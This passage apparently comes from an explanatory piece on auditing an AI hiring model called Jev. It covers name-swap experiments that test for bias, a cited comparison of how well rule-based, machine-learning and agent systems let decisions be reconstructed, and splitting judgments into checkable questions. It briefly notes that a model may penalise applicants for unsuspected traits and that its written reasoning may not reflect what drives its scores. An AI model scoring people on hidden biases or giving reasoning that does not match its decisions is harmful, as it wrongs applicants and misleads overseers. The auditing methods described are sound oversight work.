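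Experiments can replace some of what is lost. An employer could take 1,000 real applications, change only the name on each, and compare Jev's scores for the two versions. At 2,000 tokens per application, this would cost about 17 cents. Willison also points out the low price, and thinks such tests matter even more for decision models than for ordinary ones. The comparison measures whether the name changes the score, which written reasoning does not. But experiments can find only the biases that somebody thinks to test, and a model might mark down applicants for a hobby or a turn of phrase that nobody on the hiring team suspects.

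The surrounding code also provides a record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well different designs allow an organisation to reconstruct a decision. Systems made only of fixed rules came out best, followed by machine learning combined with rules, then machine learning alone. Agents raised further problems because their decisions are spread over many steps, and it may be unclear who was responsible for each step. The comparison is theoretical, but it suggests that a Jev score inside fixed code can be easier to reconstruct than a long agent run, even though the agent produces far more text.

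A developer can improve the record by following TypeSafe's advice to split a hard question, such as whether a candidate is good, into easier ones. The program could ask separately whether the application shows five years of relevant experience, the required licence and experience of managing people, then combine the answers with a published formula. The employer could then tell a rejected candidate that the system found no evidence of the licence, and the candidate could send a copy. These answers determine the result, but nobody can guarantee that a paragraph of written reasoning does. Each answer is still a number without an explanation, but a person can check a claim about a licence far more easily than a score for being a good candidate.
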